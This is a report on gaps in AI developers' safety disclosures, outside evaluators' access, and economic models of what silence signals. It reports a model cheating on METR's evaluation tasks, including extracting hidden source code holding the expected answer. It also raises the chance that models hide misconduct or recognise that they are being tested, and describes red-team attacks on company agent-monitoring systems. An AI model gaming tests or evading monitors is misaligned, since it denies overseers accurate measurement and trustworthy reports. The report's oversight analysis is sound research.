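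1 − (1 − p)^n.

A model that solves a problem in 30 per cent of attempts would solve it at least once in eight independent attempts 94 per cent of the time. Real gains are smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and the system may select a wrong answer.

The formula also applies to harmful replies. If a model gives a harmful answer in 1 per cent of attempts, a batch of eight will contain at least one about 7.7 per cent of the time. Whether users see it depends on how the system selects a reply. A system that selects for completeness might choose the harmful answer over seven refusals, whereas one that checks for safety would discard it.

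In August 2025, OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking's results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5's Pro setting, except in biology. It said it made the exception because parallel computation can improve performance on some tests and GPT-5 Thinking was already near the High threshold. OpenAI seems to have considered a second test worthwhile when a better score could change its decision about safeguards.

That rule is sensible for deciding how to protect a release. If OpenAI already treats the ordinary version as High and gives the Pro version the same safeguards, another High result would not change them. A new test would matter if the Pro version might reach Critical, or might reach High in an area where the ordinary version did not. But readers also use system cards to follow what the best available systems can do, and a score below those systems' maximum misleads them even if it leads to the right safeguards.

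xAI's cards offer some evidence on how well one version stands in for another. On the virology test, Grok 4 scored 60 per cent through the API and 71 per cent in the consumer app, though on BioLP-Bench the app did slightly worse. For Grok 4.20, xAI compared a single agent with a group of agents working together. The group was about as resistant to jailbreaks, with violation rates of 2 per cent against 1, but its confidence in its answers was less accurate. The calibration error, which would be zero if stated confidence always matched accuracy, rose from 0.19 to 0.26. These systems may work differently from OpenAI's Pro setting. Still, the results suggest that refusal scores carry over fairly well and that scores for knowledge and reliability may not.

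xAI left the same gap as OpenAI at the point where a difference would matter most. It tested Grok 4.20's dangerous capabilities only in the single-agent mode. Its card for the original Grok 4 didn't mention Grok 4 Heavy at all, although PYMNTS's *xAI Releases Grok 4 AI Models* (2025) reports that xAI had used Heavy's benchmark scores to promote the launch.

### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published the same day, covers only GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity.

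Two researchers then published *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* on the forum LessWrong ("SOTA" means state of the art). They argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research, and that, as far as they knew, OpenAI had released it without any safety evaluations. They said OpenAI might have run tests privately. They also thought the model was highly unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's existing safeguards, such as its classifiers for weapons-related requests, would apply to it.

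While evaluating another company's model, the researchers had meant to run GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, but they accidentally selected GPT-5.2 Pro and spent about $6,000. Pro scored 78.3 per cent on Fig-QA, the part that tests whether a model can interpret figures from biology papers. When they looked for an official result to compare this with, they found that OpenAI had published no system card for GPT-5.2 Pro, which had come out in December 2025.

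The score is high. In its Grok 4.20 card, xAI reports a human baseline of 77 per cent on the same test and a score of 66 per cent for its own model. But reading figures is a general research skill, and a single accidental run is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The researchers noticed "quite a high uplift" from the Pro setting, which is suggestive, but to measure it they would need to run GPT-5.2 Thinking under the same conditions.

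Readers soon pointed out that OpenAI had already explained its approach for o3-pro and again in the GPT-5 card, that other people had already criticized that approach, and that Pro was probably not a separate model. In a prominent correction, the researchers wrote that the problem went back at least to o3-pro, that Pro versions were "probably just fancy scaffolding" around the Thinking models, and that they should have looked into this before publishing. "Scaffolding" here means software that runs a model several times and combines the results.

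They still recommended that outsiders test such systems quickly after release. They argued that the complete system can do meaningfully more in dangerous fields than the model alone, and that OpenAI showed it knew this when it decided to retest GPT-5 Pro in biology.

The correction considerably weakens the original charge. OpenAI had published a full system card for what was probably the same set of weights, whereas "released without safety evals" suggests an unexamined model. It is still fair to criticize OpenAI more narrowly for selling Pro and advertising it with separate, higher benchmark scores when customers could find no safety results for it. A system card is supposed to cover the model together with its product setting, and Pro differs only in that setting.

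OpenAI could have answered most of this in a paragraph stating that GPT-5.4 Pro used the same weights and safeguards and listing any tests repeated in the Pro setting. Readers would then have known whether OpenAI had checked the areas where extra computation matters. OpenAI had told users which card applied to o3-pro, but for the later Pro versions, readers had to infer from other documentation that the same reasoning held.

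### Four kinds of gap

These cases call for different remedies, though people often describe them all as a "missing safety report". A company that has already run its tests can publish the results at once, but otherwise it must run the tests first. A launch can also have several gaps, as with Grok 4, whose model card was late and left out Grok 4 Heavy.

The public evidence doesn't show which kind of gap exists for two of the models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 Pro. For each, OpenAI may have tested the model for dangerous capabilities and kept the results private, or it may have relied on its tests of other models. The table includes the cases with better evidence.

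| Kind of gap | Cases | Basis for the classification | What readers still couldn't tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests not run | GPT-5's Pro setting, except in biology | OpenAI's own statement in the GPT-5 card | Whether extra computation changed the other results |
| Tests run but unpublished | Gemini 2.5 Pro's dangerous-capability tests, as of the April 2025 card; Grok 4's, as of July 2025 | Google's list of evaluations; a statement by xAI's adviser | How demanding the tests were and what they found |
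| Late publication | Gemini 2.5 Pro (22 days to the first card, 94 to the updated one); Grok 4 (six weeks); deep research (weeks); GPT-4.1 (a month, and only some results) | Dates of launch and publication | In Grok 4's case, whether the filters were in place from the start |
| Publication for another version | o3-pro (o3's card); GPT-5.4 Pro (GPT-5.4 Thinking's card); Grok 4 Fast (a near-final checkpoint); Grok 4.20's group mode (single-agent tests of dangerous capabilities) | The versions named in each card or in the company's statements | How far the results carried over to the product on sale |

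## What outside testers can check

Anyone with an API account can test a model, even if its developer has published no safety report. Such tests show how the product on sale behaves. They reveal much less about what the model could do without its safeguards, and almost nothing about how the developer trained it. Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to learn those things, and developers usually set conditions.

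### What a public API reveals

The tests that work best through a public API measure what ordinary users would see, such as refusals, factual errors and resistance to known jailbreaks. Outside tests can also fill gaps in developers' disclosures. For example, the researchers who accidentally ran LAB-Bench on GPT-5.2 Pro got a score for a version that had no system card.

Dangerous capabilities are harder to measure this way. If a model refuses a question about a virus, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered correctly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on the number of requests can leave testers with too few replies for a statistically reliable result. A reply may also come from a different model than the one being tested. For example, Anthropic answers some requests to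 Claude Fable 5.2 with an older model.

Testers need many replies to detect rare failures. If each reply independently has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of seeing no harmful reply among n replies is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A tester who finds no failures in 1,000 replies can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. OpenAI predicted 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an outside tester would need about 35,000 replies to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one violation. The tester would also need conversations like those of real users, which OpenAI has but most researchers lack.

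Models with public weights are an exception, because anyone with enough computing power can examine their internals, train them further or remove their refusals. Outsiders may therefore be able to test an open model released without any safety report more deeply than a closed model with a 200-page card. However, the weights don't reveal what data the developer used.

In both cases, testing happens after the model's public release. If testers find a serious problem, the developer of a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

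### What more access adds

Charnock and colleagues divide a tester's access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They define three levels of access, AL1 to AL3.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Where it might be suitable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as the system's instructions and a list of safeguards | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk |
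| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as the company's test methods and the accuracy of its filters | Releases with a large jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and transcripts | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test results |

Testers with black-box access send inputs and read outputs, but they can still get much more than a customer does. A developer may provide a helpful-only version or turn off the filters around the model. It may also show testers the raw chain of thought, which helps them distinguish a model that can't solve a problem from one that has decided not to. Checkpoints from different stages of training let testers compare the model with its earlier versions.

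Grey-box access lets testers see some of the model's internal values. If these include token probabilities, a tester can see how likely the model is to choose each letter on a multiple-choice question, at least when it answers without reasoning first. A black-box tester would have to ask the question many times to estimate this. Grey-box testers can also train the model on their own data. This may bring out abilities that no prompt revealed, so it gives a more reliable estimate of the most the model can do.

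White-box testers can see and change everything that happens inside the model as it runs. They can look for internal signs of lying, or alter the model's internal state to bring out behavior that prompts don't trigger.

Information from the developer helps testers decide where to look and how to interpret what they find. Even a short statement can help, such as OpenAI's attestation to METR in 2025 that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. But METR had to rely on that statement, whereas a full internal report would have let METR check it.

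Testers often have very little time. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. In a few days, testers can run tests they already have, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. A longer period can delay the release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the version tested at the start may differ from the one released.

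Developers also have security reasons to limit access. Outsiders can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and a malicious tester could misuse a version without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and records of everything a tester does. METR, an outside tester, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

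### How much an assessment can establish

Testers with good access to a model may still learn little about the company that runs it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a second scale, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence in a developer's safety and security claims an outside assessment can justify.

At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues call the peak of current practice, assessors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company. At AAL-4, they could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3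 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

Many of the listed authors work for organisations that carry out or promote this kind of assessment, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for it. Their main argument doesn't depend on that interest. Some safety details should stay confidential, so publishing more documents can't solve the whole problem. Someone outside the company has to see those details and report honestly on them, as financial auditors do with company accounts.

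### A normal pre-release test

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows where ordinary practice falls on both scales. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards and the raw chain of thought, all through an API (METR, 2026). It also provided a set-up guide, answers to a questionnaire, benchmark scores and reports of internal incidents. All the model access was black-box by Charnock and colleagues' definition, so the test was at AL1, though METR received somewhat more information than that level requires. The assurance level was about AAL-1, because METR mainly examined one model and relied on what OpenAI chose to share.

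METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
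| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

One scoring decision changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20, and METR didn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores from OpenAI. The conclusion is plausible, but less independent than readers might assume from the term "external evaluation".

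METR found it reassuring that the model cheated openly and that OpenAI had detected and shared other incidents, since OpenAI would then probably notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because they could have learned to hide their misconduct. A falling rate of misconduct in a system card is therefore hard to interpret. Testers using an API can't determine whether a model has improved or become better at evading detection. According to METR, that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

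METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication. METR says both sides understood the approval as a check for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warns the public not to rely on the test as formal oversight. METR had accepted the same approval requirement for its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

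The version that outside testers receive can be more or less capable than the one released. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave METR an early version that was better at AI research than the released model, according to Mowshowitz. METR judged this version a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely to automate Anthropic's research fully. The released model should be even less likely to do so, since it is weaker at AI research. Tests of the early version are less useful for judging the released model's behavior, which later training may have changed.

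METR again relied partly on the developer's results. Anthropic had told it that the model solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work.

Testers can also see how a model behaved without knowing why. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had low rates of deception, but Apollo Research noted that the model might have been honest or might have recognized that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full transcripts of the company's own tests could help distinguish the two. Testers receive that kind of information only at AL3.

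### Checking the company's reasoning and safeguards

Outsiders can also review a developer's argument that its models are safe, which can expose weaknesses that testing a model would not. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, broad questions and framing, and because people are poor at answering such questions accurately.

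METR has also tested the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system, and METR published the results in March 2026. In October it published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Without such a test, a company may sincerely but wrongly describe its monitoring as strong in a system card.

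The terms of publication can vary even for the same evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside the companies, described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR could not make that statement about its next major investigation at Anthropic.

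METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. METR couldn't do this work without that cooperation, which a company can still end.

### Is AI making Anthropic's research twice as fast?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In August, the company reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the card for Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November and quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic said it did not believe its own use of the model was doubling the overall pace of its research.

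Four days before that card came out, METR published a report that seemed to contradict it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR had unusually good access for this work. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of the evidence, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. The investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October, far longer than a normal pre-release test. On this one question, it was closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1.

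The various estimates of speed differ in what they measure.

| Estimate | What it compares | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Recent and earlier growth in benchmark scores | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 | The same, with newer models | 1.88 times (1.62 to 2.28) |
| METR's calculation | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 and before it | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
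| METR's overall judgement | Progress on well-specified tasks in October 2026 and from March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic staff's own reports | Their productivity with and without AI | About 12 times |

METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's figure of 1.88 for Mythos 5.2 is almost the same as METR's, so the two organizations largely agree on how much faster the scores are rising.

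But METR and Anthropic were answering different questions. METR's figure of 1.9 compares two periods and includes every cause of faster progress. Anthropic's denial is only about AI's effect, meaning how much faster the company is moving now than it would without AI.

METR's estimate of AI's share makes a rough conversion possible. Let a be the current pace divided by the earlier one, and s the share of the increase that comes from AI. Without AI, the current pace would be 1 + (1 − s)(a − 1) times the earlier one, so AI multiplies the pace by

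a / [1 + (1 − s)(a − 1)].

Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. With an overall acceleration of 1.9 times, the pace without AI would be 1.18 times the earlier one, and AI's effect would be 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6 times. This is below two, as Anthropic said. With the same share, AI's effect would reach two at an overall acceleration of about 2.7 times, and would be about 2.1 times at an overall acceleration of 3.

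This calculation probably understates AI's total effect, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI before October 2025. METR also stresses that the 80 per cent figure is very uncertain. The fairest reading is that METR's central estimate is consistent with Anthropic's statement, but neither organisation's evidence can rule out a twofold effect.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as reaching the threshold. He points out that Anthropic fitted its data 100 times, and in 32 of those fits the pace of progress had at least doubled. That is a good reason not to be confident that overall progress has less than doubled. It is a weaker argument about AI's own contribution, which must be smaller than the overall speedup if anything else also sped up progress. But Ajeya Cotra of METR also concluded from the report and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared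 to have already crossed the threshold.

The staff's figure of 12 is the least useful one in the table. It came from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging service, and METR considered such answers very weak evidence. The answers also concern individual productivity, and a company doesn't advance 12 times as fast just because each researcher feels 12 times as productive. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, made a more modest estimate. The amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged had risen to eight times its 2021–2024 level, and from this he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. That could be true even if overall progress had less than doubled, since research also depends on computing power for experiments.

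The benchmark scores cover tasks that software can grade, so they may exaggerate progress on work that is harder to define. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the latest figure could also look too large because earlier progress was understated. But METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause.

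On 10 November, the day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic changed its position on the threshold, though not on what it had observed. The policy applies when the company observes or expects a specified degree of acceleration. In updated documents for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", as quoted by Mowshowitz. Someone who read only the launch card would have misunderstood where Anthropic stood under its own policy.

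METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders can't judge this themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

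Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is serious, since a report on the danger of faster AI development shouldn't help developers go faster. But both reasons favour the same redactions, so readers can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much to protect its business.

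### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, as part of his call to slow AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

Companies use models internally before they release them, and may never release some of them. Launch tests miss this problem almost completely, but embedded evaluators could deal with it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had built a model more capable than Mythos 5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October. An evaluator who arrives a week before a launch misses the months when employees and AI agents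 were already using the model, while one who works inside the company could follow it from training onwards.

By early November, Anthropic had said little about how this would work. In his statement on METR's report, McCandlish said the investigation showed why such evaluators were worth having, but he also said it was separate from the commitment and had begun well before it. He didn't name the evaluators or describe what they would be allowed to see and publish. The October exercise at OpenAI resembles embedded evaluation, since outsiders spent weeks testing an internal system. But METR had done similar work at Anthropic six months before the pledges, so the exercise alone doesn't show that OpenAI has begun to keep its promise.

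METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that the terms of publication will matter as much as access. Its staff saw far more than a normal tester does, yet the public still has to take most of their conclusions on trust. An embedded evaluator who can see everything but needs the company's approval to report it would face the same problem every day. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

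## What a gap in disclosure does to trust

Trust is what people believe about a developer or its model, while trustworthiness is what the evidence warrants, and one can change without the other. If a company withholds good test results, its model is just as safe as it would have been had the company published them, but customers have less reason to rely on it. If the company publishes a long model card full of easy tests, customers may trust the model more without having better grounds to do so.

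How much a missing report should matter also depends on who is looking for it. A programmer may only want to know whether the tests cover the version on sale. A company that builds the model into its product has to answer to its customers for harmful replies, and researchers need enough detail to check the claims. A European regulator may already have the full report, and would then learn nothing new about the results from the lack of a public one. Members of the public know the least, and someone who uses a bank's chat window usually has no say in which model runs it.

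### Why silence should count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical seller of boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box, and the buyers know that he knows. He can say nothing or say something vague, such as "at least three apples", but he can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards.

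If a seller doesn't label a box with the number of apples inside, a buyer should conclude that it is empty. A seller with three apples would have said so and got a better price. The buyer should likewise read "at least six" as exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller can foresee this, so he does best by stating the true number, even when it is low.

Economists call this process unravelling. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by Smith, gives an example. Suppose students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only those with 3.8 or more reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing theirs too. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, and those between 2.45 and 2.9 gain by doing the same. This continues until only the students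 at the very bottom have nothing to gain.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. Let θ be the product's quality, x the data and r(x) what the salesman reports. He can always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion than the full data would:

E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x] for every x.

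But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, so both sides of the inequality must have the same average over all possible data. Since the left side is never smaller, the two sides are equal everywhere. The salesman therefore gains nothing by being vague. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

For AI, the argument implies that the developer with the best safety results publishes first, then the next best, until only the worst stay silent. It also implies that customers will assume the worst that a partial disclosure allows. For example, Google reported only how far Gemini 2.5 Pro's content violations had fallen, so an extreme sceptic would have assumed the highest rate that Google could honestly call low.

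### Where the argument breaks down

Outsiders often can't check a developer's claims. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which isn't detailed enough to verify. Google's statement that Gemini 4 Argon met its launch thresholds is closer to the doctor's claim, because the thresholds are undisclosed.

Independent tests could replace counting, but Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give few details of their methods. Published numbers also call for some caution, since research cited by Chae and colleagues found a significant gap between the performance that providers claimed for reused models and what those models achieved in independent use.

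Disclosure may also be costly. In a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia, which Smith explains, a firm pays a cost c to disclose its result x. It discloses only if x is at least a threshold T, where

T − c = E[x | x ≤ T].

Suppose disclosure takes c points off the benefit a developer gets from its safety score, and developers scoring below a threshold T stay silent. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so T − c equals the average score of the silent developers. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, where 100 is the safest, that average is T/2, so T = 2c. When c is 10, developers scoring below 20 stay silent, and when c is 50, nobody discloses.

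Finally, the audience may not know whether there is a result to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. One explanation, in Smith's account, is that managers sometimes have no information and can't prove that they have none. A manager with bad news can then stay silent, because investors can't tell that manager from one who has no information.

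Let p be the probability that no result exists, μ the average of all possible results, and F(T) the share of results below the threshold. An audience that reasons correctly will value silence at

T = [pμ + (1 − p) F(T) E(x | x < T)] / [p + (1 − p) F(T)].

This is the average quality of everyone who is silent, including those with no result. The table applies both models to invented safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100.

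| Situation | Tested models whose developers stay silent | Average quality of all silent models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure is free and every model has a result | None, except possibly those at 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure costs 10 points | Those below 20 | 10 |
| Disclosure costs 40 points | Those below 80 | 40 |
| 10% chance that no result exists | Those below 24 | 24 |
| 50% chance that no result exists | Those below 41 | 41 |

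If customers have even a small doubt about whether results exist, developers can hide many bad ones. If one model in ten is untested, a developer whose model scored 5 can stay silent, and customers will treat the model as if it had scored 24.

The doubt can remain even when everyone knows that a company ran tests. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces a good result but not a bad one, so when the seller is silent, buyers can't tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive. Safety tests are often inconclusive too. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its test of Mythos 5.1 for harmful manipulation was inconclusive.

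Smith suggests using the cost model when managers clearly have the information, and Dye's model when investors can't tell whether they do. By that rule, the cost model fits most flagship releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because these companies routinely test their flagships. Dye's model fits GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 Pro better, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company ran dangerous-capability tests on those versions.

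Long reports cause a different problem, which is that readers can't take in everything disclosed. In a variation of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data, and the salesman reports the k most favourable. A sensible buyer assumes that every other result is no better than the worst one reported. Someone with time to read only one page of a 217-page safety report is in much the same position. If that page summarises five good results, the reader should take it as evidence that the results left out were less good.

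### Whether people draw the inference

All this theory assumes an audience that thinks carefully about silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested that assumption in an experiment. A sender had private information and chose whether to share it with a receiver, who then had to act. The experimenters also asked both players what they believed, to compare their choices with the reasoning behind them.

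Senders shared favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Those who withheld more did so largely because of how they expected receivers to act, and on average they were right. Withholding bad news worked because many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback.

An invented example shows why feedback matters. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5, each grade is equally common, and buyers assume that a silent seller is average, a 3. Sellers with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, so the true average among silent sellers is 1.5. If buyers learn the real grade after every purchase, they will soon lower their guess to 1.5. Sellers with a 2 will then disclose, and buyers will learn to assume that a silent seller is a 1.

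People who buy access to AI models rarely get such feedback. A model that could help make a weapon may never do so for a particular customer, and a developer that withholds a bad result doesn't usually publish it later. This market therefore looks more like the conditions in which Jin and colleagues found too little scepticism than those in which people learn. Some buyers may do better than the players in the experiment, since large companies can employ specialists and ask a developer for private results, but a laboratory game can't show how many do.

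### How much silence should change an estimate

To interpret a missing safety report, a reader needs to know how often developers withhold clean results and how often they withhold worrying ones. Suppose that 20 per cent of models have worrying results, and that developers publish reports for 90 per cent of clean models but only 50 per cent of worrying ones. Of 1,000 models, 800 are clean, and 80 of those have no report. The other 200 are worrying, and 100 of those have no report. A model without a report therefore has a 100 in 180 chance of being worrying, or 56 per cent, nearly three times the rate among all models.

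If developers publish reports for 50 per cent of clean models and 45 per cent of worrying ones, 400 clean models and 110 worrying ones have no report. A model without a report then has a 22 per cent chance of being worrying. Many more models lack a report than before, but a missing report is much weaker evidence that a model is worrying.

| Clean models with a report | Worrying models with a report | Silent models per 1,000 | Chance that a silent model is worrying |
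| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 50% | 180 | 56% |
| 50% | 45% | 510 | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 500 | 20% |
| 4% | 0% | 968 | 21% |

The general rule is that silence multiplies the odds of a worrying result by

(share of worrying models without a report) / (share of clean models without a report).

In the first row the ratio is 0.5 / 0.1, or 5, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 5 to 4. When the two shares are equal, the odds don't change.

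The last row resembles a market in which hardly any developers publish reports. Even if no worrying model ever had a report, the lack of one would raise the chance that a model is worrying by less than one percentage point, because nearly all clean models lack reports too. At the rate of 3.6 per cent that SemiAnalysis found among nine Chinese companies, a missing report is very little evidence about any one model. A missing report for an OpenAI or Anthropic flagship is stronger evidence, because those companies usually publish one.

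Nobody knows what share of omissions hide poor results, since outsiders can't see what went unpublished. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of unannounced changes to developers' safety frameworks, argues that if the people who write a changelog record only the changes they had in mind, its omissions will be uneven but won't favour any direction. Omissions that mostly conceal weaker commitments would need another explanation. The same test applies to safety reports. If a company omits results for small models because its staff are busy, the omissions shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of the models' safety, but omissions that cluster around poor scores should change it.

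Silence is more surprising from a developer that has promised to publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50 per cent for sharing evaluation results. The developer said it would aim to share information with governments about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk, but it did not commit to publishing evaluation reports on the models it deployed. When a company like that publishes nothing, it breaks no promise, so customers learn less from its silence.

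These calculations also leave out models that nobody tested. The developer of an untested model has no bad result to hide, so its silence is only weak evidence of how dangerous the model is. But releasing a powerful model without testing it is a reason to trust the developer less, even if the model later proves harmless.

### What surveys and buying habits show

No published study appears to isolate the effect of a missing safety report on trust, and existing surveys and experiments address broader questions. Researchers could measure this effect by offering similar customers the same model with and without a report, then comparing what they believe and buy.

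*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures trust in AI companies by averaging three answers. Respondents rate their trust in the companies from 1 to 7. They also say whether they trust the creators of large language models to put safety over profits, and whether they trust an AI's creators to control all current and future versions of it. For those two questions, "no" counts as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7.

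None of the three questions mentions published tests, so a low score could reflect news about jobs or privacy as easily as a missing report. The average also gives the same score of 4 to people with different views. One person might be unsure about everything and rate the companies at 4. Another might give the same rating and trust companies to put safety first, but doubt that they can control their models. A good safety report might reassure the first person but do nothing for the second, whose doubt extends to models that don't exist yet.

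The survey measures trust in the technology separately, with questions about chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI. This is useful because a person can distrust a developer and still rely on its chatbot every day. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large preregistered experiment, likewise studies trust in a product, so it can't show how people judge a developer that withholds its test results.

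Evidence on what buyers read is also indirect. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined what popular models on Hugging Face have in common. The documentation features that mattered most help a programmer understand the model, try it, trace it to related work or code, and cite it. The study's 31 features didn't include safety information. A keyword check of 18 popular model cards found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12.

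Two-thirds is a fairly high share, but the check covered only popular cards. If two-thirds of unpopular cards also have such sections, then having one is unrelated to popularity. Even a clear difference between the two groups wouldn't prove that users want safety information, since well-known developers tend to attract more downloads and may also write fuller cards. A company that pays for access to GPT-6.2 may also choose differently from someone who downloads a free model.

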